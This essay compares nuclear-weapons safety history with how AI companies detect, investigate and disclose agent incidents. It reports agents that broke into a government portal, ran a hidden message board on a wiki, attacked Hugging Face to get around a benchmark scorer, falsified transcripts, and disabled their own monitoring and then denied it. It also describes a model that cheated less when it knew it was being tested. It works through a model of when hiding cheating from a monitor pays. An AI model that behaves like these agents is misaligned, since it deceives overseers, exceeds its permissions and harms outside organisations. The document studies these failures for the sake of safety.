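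The Red Teams would have had no power to halt anything themselves. That was tolerable for a review of designs, which can take months, but AI agents can do a great deal of damage before anyone reaches the chief executive. A safety authority at an AI company would need the power to stop a run before explaining why, and to block a restart until it approves. It would also need working tools to find and stop runs. OpenAI was still building a way to find and halt evaluations across the company when it published its report on the July attack.

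OpenAI's 30-minute rule only partly addresses this conflict. Serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, but the August announcement doesn't specify who makes the decision when the researchers are satisfied and the safety team is not.

The bomb refits could go ahead only when they did not interfere with production, and monitoring is in the same position if it has to compete with research for computers every quarter. A fixed share of computing, set in advance, would protect it better. The safety staff also need enough skill to be worth listening to. Stevens complains that the people Sandia later sent to the committee on safety policy had no experience in the subject.

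A strong safety authority could also stop too much. The Drell panel conceded that testing cannot confirm a risk as low as 1 in a million, so a demand for complete proof would halt everything. Reviewers could instead ask a team to identify the largest known hazards, show what it has done about each, and say where it lacks data. Someone senior would still need the power to overrule the reviewers when a halt would do more harm than good, but should have to put the decision and the reasons in writing. In the SRAM-A dispute, officials ignored Sandia's letters or answered them evasively, so for years nobody had to sign a decision to leave the missile on alert.

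## Secrecy that prevents learning

An organization can learn from an accident only if an account of it reaches people who can change something, such as voters who can press for a new policy, engineers elsewhere who can redesign the equipment, or colleagues who are about to make the same mistake. Governments and companies often withhold accident reports from the public. Separate organizations may have little reason to share reports with each other. Within one organization, a report can fail to reach the people who could use it even though nobody is trying to hide it.

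### What the public learned about nuclear accidents

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two thermonuclear bombs fell from it. Newspapers covered the crash, and the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote the next year that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, corrected some details of Lapp's account in a classified memo but concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013, 52 years after the crash.

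The Pentagon's official list of nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries. The Goldsboro entry describes how one bomb came down by parachute with little damage and the other broke apart on impact, but it omits the switch.

Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) draws on much longer internal records, including one of 245 pages that covers only 1957 to 1967. He also cites a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 nuclear weapons were involved in "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968.

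The official figure of 32 counts only events that met the Pentagon's definition of an accident, such as a fire, a lost weapon or radioactive contamination. Sandia's figure of 1,200 counts weapons, several of which could be involved in one event, and includes lesser incidents. Most of what the government withheld was minor, but safety engineers need records of minor incidents to find patterns. They may learn more about the risk of a detonation from a short circuit in a parked bomb that hurts nobody than from a crash.

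Scholars also had to wait decades. Sagan's account of the October 1962 incidents appeared in 1993, a year after the Air Force had dissolved SAC, so the command never had the chance to learn from it.

Publicity may have affected policy. Officials cut back the airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule, two accidents on allied territory that were impossible to hide. The flights continued for seven years after Goldsboro, where the public did not know how close the bomb had come to exploding. This comparison is only suggestive, because McNamara knew about the Goldsboro bomb and the military case for the flights had weakened by 1968.

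### Reports that do not reach other organizations

According to Schlosser, weapon designers with high security clearances had never seen some of the accident records he later obtained. The armed services held the weapons and recorded what went wrong with them, while Sandia's engineers worked for a separate civilian agency. Keeping the records from these engineers is harder to defend than keeping them from the public, which also kept them from the Soviet Union. The engineers already knew how the bombs worked, so withholding the records from them protected very little. It also weakened their case for refitting old weapons, which a full list of fires and electrical faults would have supported.

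A recent case in Australia is easier to follow because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

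OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. The agency's staff then spent several days confirming the weakness. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

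The news therefore took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the breach, which was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The news took another nine days to move through the Australian government. OpenAI could have shortened the second delay with a phone call, and Services Australia could have shortened the last one by treating the message as urgent.

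Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. But until September the agency could not check this for itself or repair the portal, and anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

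OpenAI also chose not to disclose an incident involving a German-language coding wiki, where its agents had been active since mid-May and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the site as a message board and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. The public found out in September, when outside researchers published their findings. OpenAI explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

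That is a weak reason for silence. A second similar incident helps show how often the problem occurs and whether it is confined to one system. The people who ran the wiki also had an interest in knowing whose agents were editing it. But earlier disclosure would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI seems to have learned about the wiki only after the attack.

### Reports that stop inside one organization

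The civilian nuclear industry provides a well-documented example of a warning that stalled without official secrecy. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water too early. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators worked out the problem before it did any damage.

Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw how serious this could be at full power. In February 1978 he wrote a memo urging the company to tell its customers not to reduce the cooling water so soon. The department that dealt with customers worried that the new instruction might cause a different problem and asked another department to settle the question. No one had settled it by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company,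 made the same mistake. A presidential commission later traced the memo's path. No one was responsible for getting it answered, though everyone who handled it was allowed to read it.

The problem is worse when the people in charge do not want to know about a risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations with a culture of "no bad news". The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond holdings, and responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced the bank to sell bonds at a loss, which started the run that destroyed it.

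Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies have similar habits, such as sidelining research on harms, passing its findings through legal and public relations departments, and treating a danger to other people as a danger to the company's reputation. Their main technology example is Meta. A former employee testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. Instagram is a social media product, so this example is only indirect evidence about companies that train frontier models.

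OpenAI's message board is more direct evidence. One team saw agents using it in May, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand its importance in July. A company may have good reasons to keep its safety, security and research teams apart. Security staff need to limit who can see credentials and unfixed weaknesses, and reviewers should not report to the people whose work they review. But when agents misbehave, the research team may suspect a training problem and the security team an intrusion, and neither may have all the facts. In September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Like Dunn's memo, each report will need a named person who has to respond to it.

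### What the published counts measure

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for a report published in May 2026, in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company had applied it.

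METR found 18 of these cases in its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies privately shared only two, on condition of anonymity. Ranking companies by this list would put Anthropic near the bottom because it published the most. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

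OpenAI began publishing its own series in September, releasing six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behavior. Less than two weeks earlier, in response to the wiki story, OpenAI had publicly conceded that it needed standards for sharing these incidents.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four most recently disclosed cases were all from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The most recent of the 19 incidents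 took place on October 6, so OpenAI published it within ten days.

The 19 and the 44 can't be added together, because the two collections use different criteria and may overlap. No one can calculate a rate from either collection, because neither reports how many agent runs the companies searched. A rise in published incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, or that a company is looking harder and disclosing more. OpenAI's delays support the second explanation for at least some of its cases, because staff found those cases by reviewing old runs.

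### What outside investigators were allowed to see

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. Investigators would establish what an agent did, then try to find out which training had encouraged the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

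In late July METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, but not the internal model that had led it. OpenAI told them it had locked that model away after the incident, so its own researchers had no access to it either.

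The agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and to events between June 26 and July 13. They were not to examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Answers to these four questions would be the most useful to another company trying to prevent a similar attack.

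OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. For the same reason, they had to leave out part of the name one agent had chosen for itself. They stated that the report noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

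Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They praise OpenAI's cooperation. The original plan was for two days, and after they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice, with more data.

METR had worked under similar constraints in the spring, when it assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could have left the project silently before approving the release of its information. METR, which has to consider whether companies will invite it back, sometimes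 held back an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it avoided encouraging comparisons between companies.

Broader access would not have solved every problem. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and those agents made mistakes that people were sometimes slow to notice. The records also lacked exact times for individual actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified as experiments. After the Cuban missile crisis, investigators at Malmstrom had to use evidence that people had altered. At an AI company, the agents under investigation may also be able to alter the record.

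Companies can prepare for investigations by deciding in advance which records to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used, and share them with investigators on request. Logs are more trustworthy if the company stores them where the agents cannot access them.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

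OpenAI's own 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack also shows how much a company will share. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it gives the fullest account of events before and after the attack but leaves out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. It also contains no computer code and none of the agents' actual messages, though OpenAI staff had shown some of those messages at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's slightly shorter report included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

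Some of this caution probably protects trade secrets. Competitors can learn how a company trains its models from an agent's reasoning, and how much computing the company can afford from the length of a run. SAC had no commercial rivals, so this reason for secrecy is new. Outsiders also have difficulty assessing it, since only the company knows what a missing passage would have revealed.

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to be careful about what they write. By early September, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had sued the company. A frank account of who ignored a warning can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it can also help a plaintiff. If companies expect every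 admission to be used against them, they will make fewer admissions, although without lawsuits some might not investigate at all.

### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require incident reporting for frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

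| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | An anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly report |
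| European Union | A serious incident, such as a death, a major cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Between 2 and 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm (5 for a major cybersecurity breach) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No routine publication |

The triggers are narrow. California's definition covers a death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

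The Medicare breach probably met none of these conditions. Whether the Hugging Face attack met one is arguable, because the agents did try to deceive a scoring system, but they did so during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the European categories. Near misses like these, with little or no damage, are largely left to the companies' judgment.

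All three reporting deadlines run from when the company finds out about an incident, or decides that one has occurred. This is fair, since a company can't report what it doesn't know about, but it means that a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report. If a 15-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it emailed the agency. The rule would not have shortened the weeks that passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

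The laws are also designed mainly to inform governments. Services Australia would not have learned from a report to California's emergency office that it needed to repair its portal, and other AI companies would at best have read an anonymous summary many months later. Regulators could fix much of this by sending short, anonymous warnings to other developers as soon as they have checked a report. They could also require companies to notify any organization whose systems an agent has entered, even if the agent did no damage.

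### How aviation shares its near misses

Airlines once had the same problem. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's crew.

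The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report such incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn airlines or manufacturers about urgent hazards, and put the anonymous accounts in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of crimes or accidents, and generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly.

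The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious airline accidents but does not regulate airlines. It can investigate without being invited and can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. Federal law prevents anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This protects frank investigation, and victims can still sue the company, but they have to prove their case by other means.

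An AI version would need both kinds of body. A neutral office could collect reports of many small incidents and issue warnings, while independent investigators with METR's proposed access could examine the most serious ones. The warnings would be useful even though each company trains its own models. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If another company had noticed this in the spring and circulated a one-paragraph warning, OpenAI's responders might have paid more attention to the board they found in June.

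Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same types of airliner, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual agent might identify its developer. The office might have to leave out more detail or wait until it had similar reports from several companies. As in aviation, the reports would not provide reliable incident rates, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Aviation's database is useful because it draws attention to hazards that one crew happened to survive.

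### Information that should stay secret

Some information helps attackers more than it helps people trying to prevent accidents. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Instructions for exploiting a weakness are dangerous until the owner fixes it. The Australian documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the staff were ready. They had a legitimate reason to want a short delay, because the agency was still securing its systems.

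That reason for delaying a public announcement is also a reason to tell the affected organization at once. Other developers can usually wait until after the repair for technical details. Even then, they may need only a general description of what the agents did and which safeguard failed. An independent investigator may need to see everything, including the model, under strict security and without taking copies.

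Accounts of decisions are much less dangerous to publish. An attacker gains little from knowing when staff first noticed a problem, whom they told, and who decided the work could continue, but another company could learn a good deal. A company that cites security for withholding such an account should have to explain how an attacker could use it. Jones's conclusion about the Goldsboro switch stayed secret long after the Air Force had retired that type of bomb.

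AI companies are already far more open than SAC was. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack eight days after the intrusion ended, and about five weeks later published a detailed report. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) also described how an internal model had failed in ways the company's evaluations had not captured, which led OpenAI to pause access and build new tests. Anthropic voluntarily published 21 of the incidents on METR's list. SAC released nothing comparable about its near misses while it could still have learned from outside criticism.

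The companies still choose most of what they publish, so the amount they release is a poor measure of what they withhold. Tracking how often outsiders discover an incident first would be more informative. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and independent researchers exposed the activity on the German wiki. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself. If OpenAI's new monitoring and disclosure process work, outsiders should rarely be the first to discover an incident.

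## Blaming operators and losing honest reports

Often the only person who knows about a small error is the one who made it. The organization then learns of the error only if that person admits it, which depends largely on what happened to the last person who admitted one.

Investigators usually work backward from the damage, so they first reach the last thing somebody did, such as pressing a button or dropping a tool. They may be tempted to stop there because, as Sagan argued, blaming an operator clears the leaders and costs less than changing a procedure. Some colleagues who see the operator blamed keep their next mistake to themselves. Recorded errors then fall, and managers may take the drop as proof that punishment worked.

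In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who wrote that the search for a human cause "is bound to succeed". People build, operate and maintain every system, so an investigator can always find a person somewhere in the chain of events. Human factors are thought to have contributed to 70 to 90 percent of past accidents in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but if Hollnagel is right, that figure is of little use in preventing the next one. Rowan also distinguishes active failures, which do immediate damage, from latent ones, which are built into a design or procedure and may not show for years. An investigation that stops early usually finds only an active failure.

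Planners encourage this when they assume that operators almost never make mistakes. Rowan describes an assessment that estimated, without giving evidence, that a trained Navy operator had a one-in-a-million chance of getting one step wrong. At that rate, someone who performed the step ten times a day would get it wrong about once in 270 years. Managers who believe such an estimate are likely to blame the operator for a real mistake, even though the estimate may be wrong.

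### The dropped socket at Damascus

On September 18, 1980, two airmen were working in the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, because the pressure in one of its tanks was low. A socket weighing about eight pounds came off the ratchet that one of them, David Powell, was using. It fell about 80 feet, bounced and pierced the missile's fuel tank. Fuel leaked into the silo for more than eight hours and exploded at about three the next morning, killing Senior Airman David Livingston and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

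The accident can be summarized as a technician dropping a tool. Even Rowan, who wants risk assessors to take a broader view of human error, gives the cause in a single clause, which mistakenly says that the technician dropped a wrench instead of a socket. The Air Force had recently begun to require a torque wrench for this job. The technician, Powell, later said that he was already underground in his protective suit when he realized he had brought the ratchet, and that he decided to carry on. Using the ratchet was therefore a violation, meaning a deliberate departure from a rule by someone who intends no harm, while dropping the socket was an error.

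Neither explains why one falling socket could destroy a missile. The socket fell through a gap beside the work platform, and nothing below could catch it before it hit a thin-walled tank of toxic fuel. The Air Force also knew that the Titan II, on alert since 1963, was hazardous. In January 1978 a leak at the same site made people nearby ill, and that August a leak at a site in Kansas killed two airmen. In *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser describes how airmen from the base that ran the Arkansas missiles met secretly with an aide to Senator David Pryor to report leaks and worn-out equipment. They evidently felt safer telling a senator's office than their own commanders.

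After the explosion, Air Force Secretary Hans Mark defended the Titan II as safe. According to Schlosser, the Air Force charged Powell with dereliction of duty for using the ratchet. It also reprimanded Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, who had gone back into the complex without permission that evening to read the tank pressures, which his superiors needed to know. Kennedy later entered again with Livingston, this time on orders, and was badly hurt in the explosion. The Air Force gave him a medal for heroism, but other airmen could still conclude from the reprimand that it was wiser to wait for permission.

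The Damascus accident is good evidence of how far blame can shift to the people closest to the damage. It is weaker evidence of how this affects reporting, because no one can count the mistakes that airmen kept quiet about afterward. The Air Force removed the hazard by retiring the Titan II, finishing in 1987.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

The loss of honest reports is easier to see at Malmstrom, where officers had rigged their missiles in 1962. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at the base had been sharing answers to monthly tests of their knowledge of missile procedures. Investigators had found the cheating by chance during an inquiry into illegal drugs. They eventually implicated about 100 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. Some of these officers had not cheated but had known about the cheating and not reported it.

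The passing score was 90 percent, and most of the officers could probably have reached it honestly. But commanders also used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100 percent. Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, concluded that they had cheated to get perfect scores, though they could have passed without cheating.

Suppose a monthly test has 30 questions and a well-prepared officer has a 97 percent chance of answering each correctly. That officer will get a perfect score only about 40 percent of the time (0.97^30), and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting twelve in a row. An officer who has the answers will get a perfect score every month. If half the officers cheat, cheats will earn about 71 percent of the perfect scores in any month, and about 94 percent of the officers with three perfect scores in a row will be cheats. A commander who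 promotes from that group will mostly reward dishonesty, and honest officers will see that cheating helps people get promoted.

False scores also hide problems that a test should reveal. If many officers miss the same question, the training is probably poor or the procedure is confusing. Nobody at Malmstrom could learn this from the scores, and the people most likely to know the scores were false had the most to lose by reporting it.

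This time the Air Force went beyond the officers who had cheated and removed nine commanders at the base. The head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also made the tests pass-fail, which took away most of the reason to pursue a perfect score. Rowan lists pressure to perform perfectly, along with fatigue and poor training, among the conditions that lead operators into errors and violations. The Air Force had to reduce that pressure as well as discipline the officers.

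### What protects staff at AI companies

AI companies have two kinds of operator. Engineers and researchers start, watch and stop the work, and agents carry out much of it.

The staff who advised on June 27 that OpenAI's evaluation could continue are obvious people to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. Punishing them might usefully make the next responder more willing to pause a run, but it would also give that responder a reason to keep vague notes. It would not create the missing rule about what to do when in doubt.

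The law mainly protects whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing or danger. California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But the protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and might exclude a researcher who designs training tasks.

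European Union law covers more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees.

A company's contracts can discourage people from speaking up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

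All these protections are designed for someone who exposes dangerous conduct, usually other people's. They do little for an engineer who wants to admit that she switched off the wrong monitor for an afternoon. Her employer may have broken no law, and the danger was probably well below the catastrophic level that SB 53 covers. NASA's reporting system for pilots is a better model because it was set up to collect people's accounts of their own mistakes. Without waiting for a law, an AI company could promise in its policies not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest error.

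The promise would need to be believable, since people often stay silent even in professions with a strong duty to report. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) cites a review from 2000 estimating that 50 to 96 percent of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

### When the operator is a model

An inquiry can stop even sooner when an AI agent was the last to act. It is usually true that the model misbehaved, and more training is an easy remedy to propose, much as retraining the operator is after a human error. The people who chose the agent's tasks, rewards and access to other systems may then never have to explain their choices.

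OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including tasks that seemed impossible, persistent agents and messages between agents. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, replies that none of these was unusual. Benchmarks often contain broken tasks, and developers build agents to persist. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and that training had reinforced improvised channels of communication that appeared during it. OpenAI published these facts itself, so its inquiry went beyond the agents' conduct. Hochberg objects to the word "rare", because a company that thinks an accident was a freak event has less reason to change its ordinary practice.

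The design of the evaluation also mattered. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks. But the agents had read about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they spent days looking for a way around that check and attacked another company along the way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check. To discover this, an investigator has to ask how the evaluation was set up and what the agents could learn about it, not just study the agents' character.

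### False accounts by agents

Investigators can interview human operators after an accident, though the operators may distort the truth somewhat. An AI agent's account can also be false, and companies increasingly rely on such accounts as agents do work that nobody watches closely.

Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in the July agents' transcripts. Some agents had already seen their answer by an improper route and mistakenly expected the scorer to find this in the transcript and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to alter the record. Some succeeded in making one command look like another. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents also discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, which the investigators could read.

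Agents can also answer direct questions falsely. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that the company thought the agents might have been too persistent in a "benign" way, but had no satisfying explanation. An investigator who relied on the agent's answer would have closed the case by mistake.

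A very good score can mislead, as it did at Malmstrom. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model almost never cheated on most of the tasks and cheated about 10 percent of the time overall, compared with about 30 percent for the next most honest model. When automated graders flagged cheating, the model's explanations looked so honest that peralice first suspected the graders were wrong. On a closer reading, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code and that the differences mattered. On one task, the model normally cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The results come from a few days of work, and peralice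 calls them very tentative.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often the most candid record of what they are doing. A company can easily make it less candid. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

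According to another figure from the same passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and those it openly mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. A manager who tracked only the model's language would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got somewhat worse.

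The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. The amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change. Hochberg cites an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which researchers penalized a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed that it meant to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the Google episode to explain why the company does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

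### Why a penalty can favor concealment

Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to show when this happens. An agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and loses it if a monitor catches it cheating. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating but only 20 percent of concealed cheating. Cheating also takes effort worth 0.05, and hiding it takes another 0.05. After subtracting effort, open cheating earns 0.05 on average (1 − 0.9 − 0.05), and concealed cheating earns 0.70 (1 − 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05). An agent that cheats does better by hiding it whenever the gap between the two detection rates is larger than the effort of hiding.

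Whether the agent cheats depends on the task. If honest work takes effort worth 0.2, it earns a net reward of 0.80 on a task the agent is sure it can do, so the penalty makes honest work the best choice again. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so concealed cheating is the better choice unless the monitor catches more than 90 percent of it. With these numbers, concealed cheating gives the highest expected reward whenever the agent thinks the chance that a task is impossible is above 12.5 percent. The launch officers at Malmstrom were in a similar position, since it was practically impossible to get perfect scores honestly for a whole year.

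Penalties can also work. Hochberg reanalyzed published training runs in which models wrote code and lost reward when a detector found signs of deception. The model's solutions passed a visible test far more often than the full set of tests in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty. However, a low detector score was not enough to show that a model was sound. Of 67 runs that looked clean on two versions of the score, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the visible test and the full set. The experiment did not measure the costs and beliefs in Hochberg's theory, so it neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

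### Where the human comparison fails

An airman who hides a mistake has usually imagined what will happen if he admits it, but a model can learn to conceal without any such thought. Training makes whatever earned a reward more likely, and a shortcut keeps its reward more often when the model doesn't mention it. Hochberg gives an example in which fear could play no part. The researcher Ofria kept a population of small self-copying computer programs and deleted any that copied themselves faster than their parents when he tested them. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it.

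The July agents were closer to the human case because they expected a check and reasoned about how to pass it. But the incident does not show that training against a monitor had taught them to conceal things.

The remedies differ as well. Managers can encourage employees to report by promising not to punish them, and some employees will report out of conscience whatever the managers promise. Whether a model reports depends on which behavior its training actually rewards. A company therefore has more control over a model than over its staff, because it can change the rewards and train the model again. But training can also make a model less candid without anyone deciding to punish candor, as in Google's accident.

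### Making an honest report pay

In one of the two alternatives to a penalty that Hochberg compares, a company repairs the test so that cheating gains nothing, even if no one detects it. Concealment then has no advantage. But developers repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, so the remaining flaws may be those that monitors cannot detect.

A company can also reward an agent for reporting that it cannot do a task. In the example above, the reward would have to exceed the 0.70 that concealed cheating earns. The company would have to check some of the reports, or agents would declare difficult tasks impossible. Suppose an honest report earns 0.80, a false one that the company catches earns nothing, and staff check about one report in seven. The agent then does best by working honestly when it is fairly confident it can do the task, and by reporting when it is not. If staff check many more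 reports than that, an unsure agent risks too much by reporting, and concealment again earns the most on some tasks. If they check fewer, the agent will report that it cannot do tasks it could have done.

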